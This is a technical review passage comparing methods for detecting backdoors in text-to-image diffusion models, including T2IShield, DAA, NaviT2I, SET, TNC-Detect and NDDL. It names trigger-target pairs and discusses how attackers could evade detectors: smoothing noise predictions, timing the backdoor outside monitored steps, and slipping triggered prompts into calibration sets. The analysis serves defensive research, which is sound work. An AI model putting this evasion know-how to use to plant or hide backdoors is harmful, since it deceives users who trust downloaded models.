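FTT caught 96% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts, but its precision was only 66%, so about a third of the prompts it flagged were harmless. If each attack's test had equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts, as the test set had overall, FTT wrongly flagged about half of the harmless prompts for VillanDiffusion and only 8% for Rickrolling. The threshold was 2.5 for both attacks, so harmless prompts apparently look different in the two backdoored models. Wang and colleagues trained the VillanDiffusion adapter on pictures of celebrity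 faces, and that alone may have changed how the model attends to ordinary prompts. A threshold set on other models can therefore produce many false alarms.

CDA has a similar problem because it learns from examples of particular attacks. It caught 86% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts when trained on examples from both Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, but only 68% when trained on examples from VillanDiffusion alone.

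T2IShield can check a flagged prompt by cutting it in half and generating a picture from each half. If one half still gives the original picture, the method keeps halving that part until only the trigger remains. If neither half does, it treats the flag as a false alarm. This located triggers with an F1 of 0.86 but took about 39 seconds per prompt, on a graphics card that needed 14 seconds to generate one picture. It would also have trouble with a trigger like "beautiful cat", because a cut between the two words deactivates the backdoor.

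### Why object swaps escape

Whether a trigger absorbs attention depends on what the backdoor is meant to do. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (2025) reports that the effect is clear for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion but absent for EvilEdit and a personalization backdoor. In the EvilEdit example, the prompt describes a "beautiful cat" walking among people, and the model draws a zebra in the cat's place. The rest of the prompt still shapes the scene, so the trigger does not need to suppress it, and the attention maps look much as they would for a clean prompt.

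The paper's own detector therefore checks each object word separately. It pairs the object word with each other word in the prompt and compares the pair's keys and values in the cross-attention layers with those of the object word alone. An ordinary adjective should leave the object's meaning mostly intact, so "beautiful cat" should stay close to "cat". If adding one word repeatedly causes a large change in the object's keys and values, that word is probably the trigger. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* reports better results than T2IShield's on both whole-image and object-swap backdoors. The method suits EvilEdit particularly well because EvilEdit edits the matrices that produce those keys and values. The test would miss a backdoor that leaves these matrices and the text encoder alone and changes only later layers of the denoiser.

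### How quickly attention leaves the end of the prompt

CLIP's tokenizer ends every prompt with a marker whose embedding serves as a summary of the whole text. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the T2IShield group, measures how fast the attention map of this end-of-text token changes. Attention moves from the summary to the important words quickly with a harmless prompt but more slowly with a triggered one. The group attributes the slower shift to the fixed pattern the model has learned to produce.

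Their simpler variant, DAA-I, adds up the difference between the end-of-text token's rate of change and everyone else's:

$$\text{DAA-I} = \sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\Big(\big\|M_L^{j+1}-M_L^{j}\big\|_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i<L}\big\|M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\big\|_F\Big)$$

$M_i^j$ is token $i$'s map at step $j$, counted from the start of generation, and token $L$ is the end-of-text marker. The sum starts at $t=3$ and covers three changes ($s=2$). Harmless prompts mostly score above zero and triggered ones below, so the threshold of 0.00048 is close to zero.

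DAA-I treats the maps as unrelated to one another, although tokens compete for the same attention. The other variant, DAA-S, gives each token a state $x_i$ that evolves according to

$$\dot{x}_i = \gamma_i x_i + c\sum_{j} W_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i)$$

The coefficient $\gamma_i$ is negative, so the first term pulls each state towards zero. The second pulls it towards the states of tokens with similar maps, where $W_{ij}$ is 1 for the most similar pair and 0 for the least similar. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $-10$ for the end-of-text token and $-1$ for the rest, solve the equation numerically, and compare rates of change as before. This adds a lot of complexity for a small gain in average AUROC, from 0.86 to 0.88. The choice of token mattered far more, as the AUROC of DAA-S fell to 0.64 when they used the marker at the beginning of the prompt instead.

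The test conditions somewhat favored the detector. For each of five attacks, Wang and colleagues trained backdoors with six different triggers, used four to choose the steps and thresholds, and tested on the other two. The detector was therefore tested on new triggers from attack methods it had already been tuned on. They also left out triggered prompts that failed to produce the target.

One of the five attacks was IBA, which members of the same group published in 2025. IBA alters the text encoder and uses syntax as its trigger. For example, "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor, but "The child drew on big paper at table" does not. IBA's training also suppresses some of the traces that earlier detectors relied on.

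DAA-S reached an F1 of 0.99 on Rickrolling, 0.97 on VillanDiffusion, 0.75 on EvilEdit, 0.67 on IBA and 0.60 on BadT2I. The IBA and BadT2I scores are poor, because a detector that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.67 in a test with equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts (50% precision and 100% recall).

The AUROC values show that the two failures have different causes. On BadT2I the AUROC was 0.61, so the scores only weakly separated triggered prompts from clean ones. On IBA it was 0.98, so the scores separated them almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. T2IShield's FTT had a more severe threshold problem on IBA, with an AUROC of 0.94 but an F1 below 0.01.

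Wang and colleagues also tested moving a backdoored component to another pipeline. They put a Rickrolling text encoder into Stable Diffusion v1.5 and into Realistic Vision, a heavily fine-tuned relative, and kept the detector settings chosen on v1.4. DAA-S stayed above 0.90 on both F1 and AUROC. This is encouraging for people who swap encoders, but Rickrolling is the easiest of the five attacks to detect and the three base models are closely related.

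Because DAA uses only the early steps, it can stop a prompt before the model finishes generating the image. DAA-S took 0.41 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3.2 seconds for either T2IShield test.

### Removing one word at a time

A defender can remove a word from a prompt and measure how much the model's internal activity changes. Zhai, Li and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called NaviT2I in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025). They found that removing a trigger token changes the denoiser's activations more than removing an ordinary token, and that the difference is largest in the first denoising steps.

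NaviT2I masks one word of the prompt at a time, replacing it with a blank padding token and skipping very common words such as "the". It runs one denoising step on the original prompt and on each masked copy, with the same starting noise. For each copy, it computes the average absolute difference between the copy's outputs and the original's in each layer (for convolutional layers, after averaging over positions in the picture). It sums these differences over all layers to get the activation change $\delta$.

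Some words matter more than others in any prompt. Removing "dog" from a sentence about a dog should change a lot, with or without a backdoor. NaviT2I therefore divides the activation change by the distance between the two text embeddings:

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c,\,c_k)}{\|T(c)-T(c_k)\|_2}$$

Here $c$ is the original prompt, $c_k$ is the copy without word $k$, and $T$ is the text encoder. The prompt's score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the mean of the $V_k$ values below the 75th percentile. Suppose a prompt has six words with $V_k$ values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0. The 75th percentile is about 1.18, the four values below it average 0.95, and the score is 2.0 / 0.95, or about 2.1. If the largest value were 1.3 instead, the score would be about 1.4.

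The encoder $T$ is part of the suspect pipeline, so a backdoor in it can distort the denominator as well as the numerator. NaviT2I still worked very well on Rickrolling, so this is not always a problem.

Zhai and colleagues justify using only the first step with a theorem. For an ideally trained model, the difference between the noise predictions for two prompts is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big)$$

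where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise left and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that limits how strongly a prompt and a picture can determine each other. With $\sigma_t=1$ the exponential is about 0.61, and with $\sigma_t=0.2$ it is about 0.000004. Once the picture has largely taken shape, the prompt has almost no influence. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible pictures and gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the first step carries a strong signal.

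An experiment by Zhai and colleagues supports the choice more directly. They switched between a triggered and a harmless prompt partway through generation, and the final picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

NaviT2I needs no triggered examples to set its threshold. The defender scores some harmless calibration prompts, fits a normal distribution to the scores, and flags any prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold is low enough that about 12% of harmless prompts will exceed it if their scores do follow a normal distribution.

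For most attacks, the test used 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, with triggers added to half. NaviT2I's average AUROC over eight backdoors was 0.96, compared with 0.78 for CDA. It also detected backdoors that T2IShield mostly missed, such as a patch triggered by an invisible character (0.97) and an object swap triggered by "* car" (almost 1.00).

The detector did worse when the patch's trigger was the sentence "I like this photo." (AUROC 0.90) and on EvilEdit (0.86). It judged 89% of all prompts correctly on average and 72% for EvilEdit, where guessing would give 50%. On Rickrolling, its accuracy was only 91% despite an almost perfect AUROC, probably because the threshold was low.

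A method that removes one token at a time can often detect triggers of several tokens, because attackers usually make such a trigger work only when all its parts are present, to avoid setting it off by accident. Removing any part then deactivates the backdoor and produces a large change. A trigger that still worked with a word missing would be harder to catch, but it would probably also fire on more harmless prompts.

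NaviT2I also depends less on the U-Net than the attention-map methods do. Zhai and colleagues tested it against two Rickrolling backdoors in Stable Diffusion v3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. The AUROC was still almost 1.00 for the backdoor that replaced the whole scene, but fell to 0.83 for the one that changed only the style. T2IShield could not run on this model because it needs the U-Net's attention maps.

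### Turning the attention scores up and down

A disturbance can also go inside the attention calculation and leave the prompt as it is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, present a detector called SET that multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ and measures how much the layer's output moves:

$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V, \qquad D(\lambda) = \text{MSE}\big(R^{\lambda},\,R^{1}\big)$$

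$S$ is the matrix of scores, $QK^T/\sqrt{d}$, and MSE is the mean squared error. A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly among tokens, while a factor above 1 concentrates it on the token with the highest score.

An example with two tokens shows why this might expose a trigger. Suppose one image position has scores $(a, 0)$ for the tokens, whose values are 1 and 0. The layer's output is then the attention weight of the first token, $1/(1+e^{-\lambda a})$. Take $a=1$ for an ordinary word that receives somewhat more attention than its neighbour, and $a=4$ for a trigger that receives nearly all the attention.

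| | Output at $\lambda=0.2$ | Output at $\lambda=1$ | Output at $\lambda=7$ | Squared shift at 0.2 | Squared shift at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word, $a=1$ | 0.550 | 0.731 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.072 |
| Dominant trigger, $a=4$ | 0.690 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.085 | 0.0003 |

Weakening the attention to a token changes the output more for the trigger than for the ordinary word. Strengthening it barely changes the output for the trigger, which already had nearly all the attention. The pattern of shifts across several scaling factors is therefore more informative than the shift at any one of them. A real trigger may not dominate attention this way, and it could also change the output through unusual values $V$.

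Li and colleagues give a general version of the argument for factors near 1. In the two-token case with values $v_1$ and $v_2$ and scores $a$ and $b$, the output's rate of change at $\lambda=1$ is

$$p_1\,p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the attention weights. This gives 0.197 for the ordinary word above and 0.071 for the trigger. For small changes in $\lambda$, $D(\lambda)$ grows as the square of this rate times $(\lambda-1)^2$. Li and colleagues prove that harmless and triggered prompts separate near $\lambda=1$ if their average squared rates differ. They assume this difference and don't derive it from the presence of a backdoor. Their theorem also leaves open which group responds more strongly.

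SET uses factors far from 1 (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20). For each factor, it measures the shift in selected cross-attention layers during the first five denoising steps, then combines the results into one vector. During these runs it also scales the self-attention scores, which control how parts of the picture influence one another, so that the disturbance spreads further.

The remaining task is to decide which vectors are normal. SET runs 1,000 harmless prompts through the suspect model and trains a small network to place their vectors close to a fixed centre $c$. The training minimises

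$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \|z_i-c\|^2-R^2\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the position of prompt $i$ and $N$ is the number of prompts. The radius $R$ is small if the harmless prompts lie close together, and $\nu$ controls roughly what share of them may fall outside. A new prompt counts as triggered if it lands outside the radius. Because this measures distance in any direction, SET doesn't have to know in advance whether a trigger will make the response larger or smaller.

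Li and colleagues compared SET with the earlier detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with triggers in half of the prompts. The table gives AUROC, with accuracy in brackets. (Other papers report rather different scores for some of the same pairs.)

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 1.00 (86%) | 0.73 (68%) | 0.72 (64%) | 0.36 (42%) | 0.41 (40%) |
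| T2IShield, CDA | 1.00 (98%) | 0.96 (87%) | 1.00 (97%) | 0.45 (50%) | 0.06 (49%) |
| DAA-I | 0.84 (88%) | 0.75 (74%) | 0.88 (92%) | 0.79 (73%) | 0.72 (47%) |
| DAA-S | 0.96 (94%) | 0.82 (86%) | 0.97 (98%) | 0.77 (65%) | 0.78 (49%) |
| NaviT2I | 1.00 (88%) | 1.00 (93%) | 1.00 (93%) | 0.71 (61%) | 0.55 (52%) |
| SET | 1.00 (98%) | 1.00 (97%) | 1.00 (99%) | 0.83 (65%) | 0.93 (65%) |

SET averaged an AUROC of 0.951 and an accuracy of 84.8%, which are 0.091 and 6.5 percentage points higher than DAA-S, the best earlier method on both averages. Most of the gain over DAA-S comes from VillanDiffusion and IBA. However, at least one older detector did about as well as SET on each of the three easier attacks, which include VillanDiffusion, and the simple DAA-I was more accurate than SET on EvilEdit.

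An accuracy of 65% is poor for a detector meant to block triggered prompts. If SET's false positive rate on EvilEdit and IBA was as low as it must have been on the easier attacks, it caught only about a third of each attack's triggered prompts. As with DAA, the score separates IBA's prompts quite well, but the boundary is in the wrong place, and a defender without triggered examples has no obvious way to move it.

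CDA's AUROC of 0.06 on IBA means that it almost always rated triggered prompts as more normal than harmless ones. Reversing its rule would raise that AUROC to 0.94 but make CDA useless for detecting Rickrolling.

SET's dependence on its settings is a bigger worry. When Li and colleagues stopped scaling self-attention, the average AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.34. Changing the number of calibration prompts from 1,000 also lowered it, to 0.62 with 800, 0.45 with 1,200 and 0.70 with 1,500. They suggest that too few prompts describe normal behaviour badly and that extra ones can make the normal region too wide. That may be true, but it hardly explains why adding 200 harmless prompts turned a very good detector into one slightly worse than guessing.

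The default settings in these trials have the same average scores as the main results, so Li and colleagues appear to have compared settings on the same five attacks they used to evaluate the method. A defender facing an unknown backdoor could not choose settings that way. Their AUROC is therefore probably higher than SET would achieve on a new attack. The scaling effect may still be real, since it also appears in the raw attention outputs before any training.

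### What counts as normal

T2IShield and DAA set their thresholds using models with known backdoors, whereas NaviT2I and SET calibrate on harmless prompts in the suspect model. Calibrating on the suspect model seems better for downloaded models, because fine-tuning can change how ordinary prompts behave. But it works only if the calibration prompts don't activate the backdoor.

A rare character used as a trigger is easy to keep out of the calibration prompts. But "beautiful cat" could easily turn up in a large set of ordinary captions, and a sentence structure like IBA's is even harder to exclude. A few triggered prompts in the calibration set would widen the range that NaviT2I treats as normal and raise its threshold. SET has some protection because it discards the most distant calibration prompts when it computes the centre, but it includes them again when it learns the radius.

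The problem is more serious if the trigger is not in the prompt. Every backdoor in these tests sits in one component and responds to the text. If a backdoor instead responded only to the presence of another component, and that component was already loaded, every calibration prompt would run with the backdoor active. NaviT2I would have no trigger word to remove, and SET would learn the backdoored responses as normal.

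## Does the step-by-step course of denoising give away a triggered prompt?

A triggered prompt often disturbs the course of denoising, even when the first step looks normal. Two detectors from 2026 are designed to detect this disturbance. TNC-Detect compares the noise predictions at neighbouring steps. It classified 86% of prompts correctly on average, but only about 75% when the backdoor swapped one object for another. NDDL trains a small network to predict how normal denoising proceeds. It classified 97% to 99% of prompts correctly on Stable Diffusion v1.5, though the test was probably easier.

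Like SET, both detectors learn what is normal from harmless prompts. DAA also measures changes between steps, but only in attention maps, and it takes its thresholds from known backdoors.

### How small deviations add up

A backdoor may change the noise prediction only slightly at each step. These changes can add up if they point in a similar direction, whereas random ones would mostly cancel and barely affect the picture. In *DADet*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied models that take a picture as input and produce, for instance, a variation on it. They found that an attack's deviations point in much the same direction from step to step. In an experiment with deliberately misleading input pictures, they tracked the difference between an attacked run and a normal one. At step 400, counting down from 1,000, the direction of this difference had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with its direction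 at the start (1 means identical). For random noise of the same size, the similarity was 0.28.

Deviations change the final picture much more when they point in the same direction at every step. Fifty deviations of size 1 add up to 50 if they share a direction, but typically to about 7, the square root of 50, if their directions are random.

The DADet detector partially denoises several noise samples and estimates the finished picture from each. It flags the input if the estimates resemble one another but not the input picture, and it reached an F1 of about 0.99 on backdoors. A text prompt comes with no picture to compare against, but deviations should still accumulate in a similar way if a text trigger keeps pushing the denoiser towards one target.

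### Disagreement between neighbouring steps

In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind T2IShield) designed TNC-Detect for an outside auditor who checks an image service without seeing the model's weights. Under what the paper calls gray-box access, the auditor sees the noise prediction at every step but no attention maps or neuron activations. The service also supplies the noise predictions from 500 harmless prompts.

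For a prompt $c$, the detector measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\ \hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, but a high value means the predictions disagree. With a harmless prompt, the value follows a fairly steady course. With a triggered prompt, it jumps at certain steps, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the backdoor forcing the run off its normal path.

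A single cut-off for all steps works badly because harmless runs fluctuate much more at some steps than at others. TNC-Detect therefore sets a separate limit for each step,

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\,\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over the harmless prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 at the step with the largest spread and rises to 6 at the step with the smallest. The detector checks the first 60% of the run and flags the prompt if any step exceeds its limit.

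The multipliers are large because every step checked is another chance for a false alarm. If the values were independent and normally distributed, a limit of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about 0.13% of harmless prompts at each step. That would add up to 4% of harmless prompts over the 30 or so steps checked in a 50-step run, and 33% over the 300 checked in a 500-step run. Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the true figures should be lower, but longer runs would still produce more false alarms.

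TNC-Detect needs little extra computation, because the service computes the noise predictions anyway. Wang and colleagues count about 8 denoising steps per detection, compared with 7 for NaviT2I and 50 for T2IShield. The figure of 8 must mostly describe triggered prompts, since the detector passes a harmless prompt only after checking the whole window.

### Five backdoors, two of them still hard

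Wang and colleagues tested five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 500 harmless and 500 triggered prompts for each. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

| Backdoor | Trigger and target | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Invisible character adds a patch | 91.4% (0.95) | 93.8% (0.97) |
| BadT2I | "I like this photo." adds a patch | 74.5% (0.86) | 91.2% (0.96) |
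| VillanDiffusion | Made-up word replaces the whole image | 93.9% (1.00) | 96.2% (1.00) |
| EvilEdit | "Beautiful dog" produces a zebra | 63.4% (0.75) | 74.4% (0.80) |
| Personalization backdoor | Placeholder word turns a dog into a toy | 52.7% (0.66) | 74.9% (0.81) |

The average accuracy was 86.1%, against 75.1% for NaviT2I, the best of the earlier methods tested. The 11% gain that the paper reports is in percentage points. Almost all of it comes from the sentence trigger and the two object swaps. On the other two backdoors, the gain was only about two points.

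The personalization backdoor is the clearest case for monitoring more of the denoising process. It disturbs the early noise predictions only slightly and causes larger anomalies in the middle or later. NaviT2I, which examines only the first step, did little better than guessing on this backdoor.

TNC-Detect's 74% accuracy on EvilEdit is hard to interpret. In the paper's repair experiments, this backdoor produced a zebra for only 47% of triggered prompts. A detector that flagged exactly those prompts would be 73% accurate. TNC-Detect may therefore be better than its score suggests, if the triggered prompts it missed were mostly ones where the backdoor failed. But every triggered EvilEdit prompt mentioned a dog and no harmless one did, so TNC-Detect may have gained some accuracy by reacting to dogs. The test cannot distinguish this from a reaction to the backdoor.

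Low attack success can't explain the similar score on the personalization backdoor, which produced its target 93% of the time.

Results on newer models were mixed. Excluding VillanDiffusion, average accuracy was 84% on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5, and 79% on SDXL, a larger successor. On SDXL, the AUROC for detecting EvilEdit was only 0.65. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium uses a transformer as its denoiser and does not predict noise directly, so Wang and colleagues compared successive partly denoised latents instead. They tested only the two BadT2I backdoors on this model and got 81% accuracy, while NaviT2I performed at chance.

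After detection, the paper's method repairs the model by fine-tuning it only around the denoising steps where the detector found anomalies. Across four backdoors, this cut the average attack success rate from 85% to 1.5%.

### Attempts to hide the disturbance

Wang and colleagues also attacked their own detector by training backdoors with a penalty on differences between neighbouring noise predictions. A stronger penalty made detection worse, but it also visibly damaged the pictures, with or without the trigger. That damage would be a problem for an attacker who wants people to download the model.

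Wang and colleagues then tried to confine the backdoor to the last 40% of the run, which TNC-Detect doesn't check, but the target never appeared. It always appeared when they confined the backdoor to the first 60%, which the detector does check. They explain this by saying that late steps only adjust fine detail. That is convincing for BadT2I's patches, the only targets in this experiment, but less convincing for a target made of fine detail, such as a faint texture over the whole picture. *TEMPO-Diffusion* confines a backdoor to a limited window of steps, so an attacker has some control over timing, and Wang and colleagues did not include that attack.

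A user can also accidentally weaken the detector by changing the guidance scale. This setting controls how strongly the sampler exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and many programs let users change it. The backdoor worked at every scale tested, but detection became much worse when the limits came from harmless runs at a scale of 7.5 and the user chose another value. Measuring the limits at the matching scale restored detection, so a service would need separate limits for each scale it offers. Changing the sampler or the number of steps had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 91% and 97%.

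### Learning to predict the next step

TNC-Detect looks for one kind of anomaly. In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead try to model normal denoising in general and treat any departure from it as suspicious. Their method, NDDL, uses attention weights as well as noise predictions, so it needs access to the model's internals.

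At each step, NDDL reduces the state of the run to a short list of numbers $r_t$, in three groups:

- From one cross-attention layer, how concentrated the attention is, how complex its maps are, how much attention each token gets, and how much the layer's parallel attention heads differ.
- From the latent, its size in each channel, its energy at low, middle and high spatial frequencies, how far it moved since the last step, and how sharply that movement changed.
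- From the noise prediction, its size, variance and frequency content, and how far it moved since the last step.

A small network then learns to predict $r_{t+1}$ from $r_t$ and the step number. It trains only on harmless prompts, which the defender runs through the suspect model. For a new prompt, the error at each step is

$$E_t = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|r_{t+1}-F_\theta(r_t,t)\big\|^2$$

where $F_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $d$ is the number of values in $r_t$. NDDL divides part of the run into short windows, averages the error within each, and takes the largest average as the prompt's score. It flags the prompt if the score is more than $m$ standard deviations above the mean for harmless validation prompts.

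Taking the maximum keeps a brief disturbance from disappearing in an average over the whole run. The main experiments on v1.5 used 50 denoising steps, and windows of five steps worked better than single steps or the full run.

### When a deviation is too small to see

Li and colleagues give a simple bound on what a predictor of this kind can detect. Suppose that normal denoising follows a rule $F_t$, and that a backdoor adds a deviation $\delta_t$ to the next state. Suppose also that the network's prediction is never further than $\eta_t$ from the true rule. Then

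$$\text{harmless error} \le \eta_t, \qquad \text{triggered error} \ge \|\delta_t\| - \eta_t$$

The triggered error is the length of the vector sum of $\delta_t$ and the network's own mistake. In the worst case, the mistake points opposite to $\delta_t$ and cancels $\eta_t$ of its length.

If $\eta_t = 0.2$, harmless prompts produce errors of up to 0.2. A deviation of 1.0 gives an error of at least 0.8, well above that limit. A deviation of 0.3 gives an error between 0.1 and 0.5, so it could pass unnoticed. Only a deviation larger than $2\eta_t$, here 0.4, is certain to exceed the limit.

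A very brief deviation has to be larger to be sure of exceeding the harmless maximum, because NDDL averages squared errors over a five-step window and the other four steps might contribute nothing. A deviation at a single step would have to satisfy $(\|\delta_t\|-0.2)^2/5 > 0.2^2$, which means a size of about 0.65. If the deviation lasted for all five steps, 0.4 at each would still be enough.

The bound assumes that $\eta_t$ also holds for the unusual states that a triggered run passes through, although the network never trained on them. Larger mistakes on those states would probably help detection more often than hurt it, because they add further error. A more basic limitation is that $\delta_t$ measures change in the summary $r_t$, not in the picture. If a zebra and a dog produce similar noise sizes, frequencies and attention patterns, swapping one for the other gives a small $\delta_t$,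 even though a person would easily notice the swap.

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far a deviation can spread to later steps, but this limit would hold even if the deviation died out immediately. The measurements by Yu and colleagues are better evidence that deviations build up.

### NDDL's results

Li and colleagues used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each of five attacks. Four were BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and MasqLoRA, the LoRA adapter that turns a "cool car" into a cat. The fifth, STEBA, comes from *STEDiff* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that only a limited subset of the denoising steps is critical to inserting a backdoor. STEBA uses this to insert one up to 15 times faster.

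The same paper introduces STEDF, a detector that looks for unevenness across time steps and for an abnormal build-up of gradients from the backdoor's insertion, which STEDF models in the weights. Pan and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 99.8%.

The table gives the accuracy that Li and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion v1.5, followed by SDXL.

| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
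|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 81%, 87% | 86%, 81% | 73%, 76% |
| NaviT2I | 96%, 93% | 95%, 96% | 91%, 91% | 88%, 84% | 80%, 71% |
| STEDF | 99%, 98% | 98%, 99% | 98%, 96% | 96%, 97% | 89%, 83% |
| NDDL | 99%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 98%, 98% | 98%, 97% | 97%, 97% |

NDDL and STEDF performed about equally well on the four older attacks, but STEDF did much worse than NDDL on STEBA, even though the same researchers built STEDF and STEBA. STEBA may leave weaker traces of the kind STEDF detects, since it concentrates its changes in fewer places. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to STEDF, because Li and colleagues describe it as a way to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones but score it on individual prompts in their table.

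These scores probably overstate how well difficult backdoors can be detected. NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit is 95% here, but 72% in its own paper and 63% in the TNC-Detect test. If the harmless prompts were a random sample of user prompts, few would have mentioned a cat, while all the triggered ones did. NDDL's AUROC values are also strange. An accuracy of 96.8% on STEBA would normally go with an AUROC above 0.99 if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, but the paper reports 0.97.

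NDDL was less accurate on models with a transformer denoiser. It reached 91% on Rickrolling in Stable Diffusion v3.5 and 92% in a test on PixArt-α, another image generator. NaviT2I reached 84% and 86%.

NDDL seems to depend on combining its three groups of measurements. On BadT2I, its accuracy with a single group was 64% for attention, 60% for latent and 59% for noise. Accuracy rose to 90% with attention and latent together, and to 99% with all three.

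The weak result for noise is hard to reconcile with TNC-Detect, which used only noise predictions and got over 90% on BadT2I. NDDL's noise group includes nearly the same statistic, the size of the change between neighbouring predictions. The network receives the current change before it predicts the next one, so it may predict that a disturbance lasting several steps will continue, which could hide the signal. The tests also used different prompts, with captions in one and user-written prompts in the other.

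The findings on timing also conflict. Wang and colleagues placed BadT2I's anomalies in the first 20% of the denoising run. In NDDL's test of the same attack, the first 15 of 50 steps were the least useful for detection and the middle 15 were the most useful. A defender who could monitor only part of the run would therefore choose different steps depending on which paper they followed.

### Finding the trigger words

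Once NDDL has flagged a prompt, it can look for the words responsible. It replaces each word in turn with several function words, such as "the" or "of", and takes the median drop in the anomaly score so that the result doesn't depend on any single replacement. It excludes function words that change the scores of harmless prompts too much. A word counts as part of the trigger if its median drop exceeds a threshold.

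On v1.5, this method found every trigger token in 99% of prompts with one-token or several-token triggers and in 96% of those with Rickrolling's special character. When the trigger was the sentence "I like this photo.", the rate was 89%, compared with 82% for NaviT2I and 74% for T2IShield. Exact recovery fell to about 87% on the two transformer models.

The search is slow because every replacement needs a new run. With five replacements for each word, a 20-word prompt needs 100 extra runs, so the method is better suited to investigating a flagged prompt than to routine screening.

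### Does learning normal behaviour generalise?

Li and colleagues argue that NDDL should work on unknown attacks because it learns only from harmless prompts. Their test supports this in one sense, since the network never trained on a triggered prompt from any of the five attacks. But all five attacks informed the detector's design. Before building it, they compared harmless and triggered runs for each attack, found that attention, latent and noise all deviated, and then used those three sources. They also compared window lengths and stages of the run on BadT2I, one of the attacks in the results table.

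TNC-Detect's designers likewise compared threshold rules on the five backdoors they used to evaluate it. So neither detector has been tested on a kind of backdoor that its designers had not already examined. Li and colleagues also did not test NDDL against an attacker who knows how it works.

Such a test might show a drop in performance, as one did for DAA. DAA's average F1 was 0.79 in its own paper, but it fell to between 0.20 and 0.66, depending on the prompts and the variant, when *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) tested it on a new attack that puts several concept swaps into one model. T2IShield scored lower, at 0.08 to 0.32. DAA's fixed thresholds may partly explain its drop, and a detector calibrated on the suspect model might have done better. That gives some hope that NDDL or TNC-Detect would generalise, but it isn't evidence that they do.

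The guidance-scale experiment strengthens the case for calibrating on the suspect model. If changing one setting in the same model makes detection much worse, limits taken from a different model could be badly wrong.

How many triggered prompts would have to slip into the calibration set to hide the backdoor? Suppose that a share $p$ of the calibration prompts are triggered and that all of these score a distance $D$ above the harmless ones, whose own spread is small by comparison. The mean then rises by $pD$ and the standard deviation is about $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a threshold of $m$ standard deviations above the mean, triggered prompts pass as normal when

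$$pD + mD\sqrt{p(1-p)} \ \ge\ D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+m^2}$$

The distance $D$ cancels, so a more extreme anomaly doesn't help. The share is 10% for $m=3$, and for TNC-Detect's multipliers it ranges from about 14% at 2.5 to 3% at 6. A phrase like "beautiful dog" is unlikely to be in one caption out of ten, so a few accidental triggers should do little harm to the threshold. They could do more harm to NDDL's network, which might learn from them how a triggered run proceeds. If the backdoor depended on a combination of components that were all loaded during calibration, $p$ could be 100%.

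## Can a backdoor be detected from prompts and images alone?

A defender who sees only prompts and finished images can detect many backdoors, but with too many false alarms for automatic blocking. UFID (2024) checks whether the picture stays the same when the prompt changes. It works well when the backdoor's target is a fixed image but poorly when the backdoor changes only part of the picture. BlackMirror (2026) looks for differences between the prompt and the picture. In tests on eight backdoors, it caught 95% of triggered prompts on average but flagged 15% of harmless ones.

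Researchers call this black-box detection. Unlike T2IShield, NaviT2I and TNC-Detect, it needs no access to what happens inside the pipeline.

### Pictures that do not change when the prompt does

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, start from the idea that a trigger overrides the rest of the input. A change to a harmless prompt should change the picture. A change to a triggered prompt should still give the target, as long as the trigger survives. UFID therefore makes several copies of each incoming prompt, four by default, and appends a random phrase such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" to each. (If the model takes only noise, UFID adds a little extra noise to the input instead.)

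The pipeline generates a picture from each version. UFID turns the pictures into embeddings with CLIP's image encoder and treats them as points in a graph, where the line between two points carries their cosine similarity. The prompt's score is the density of this graph:

$$D=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{m<n}\cos(e_m,e_n)$$

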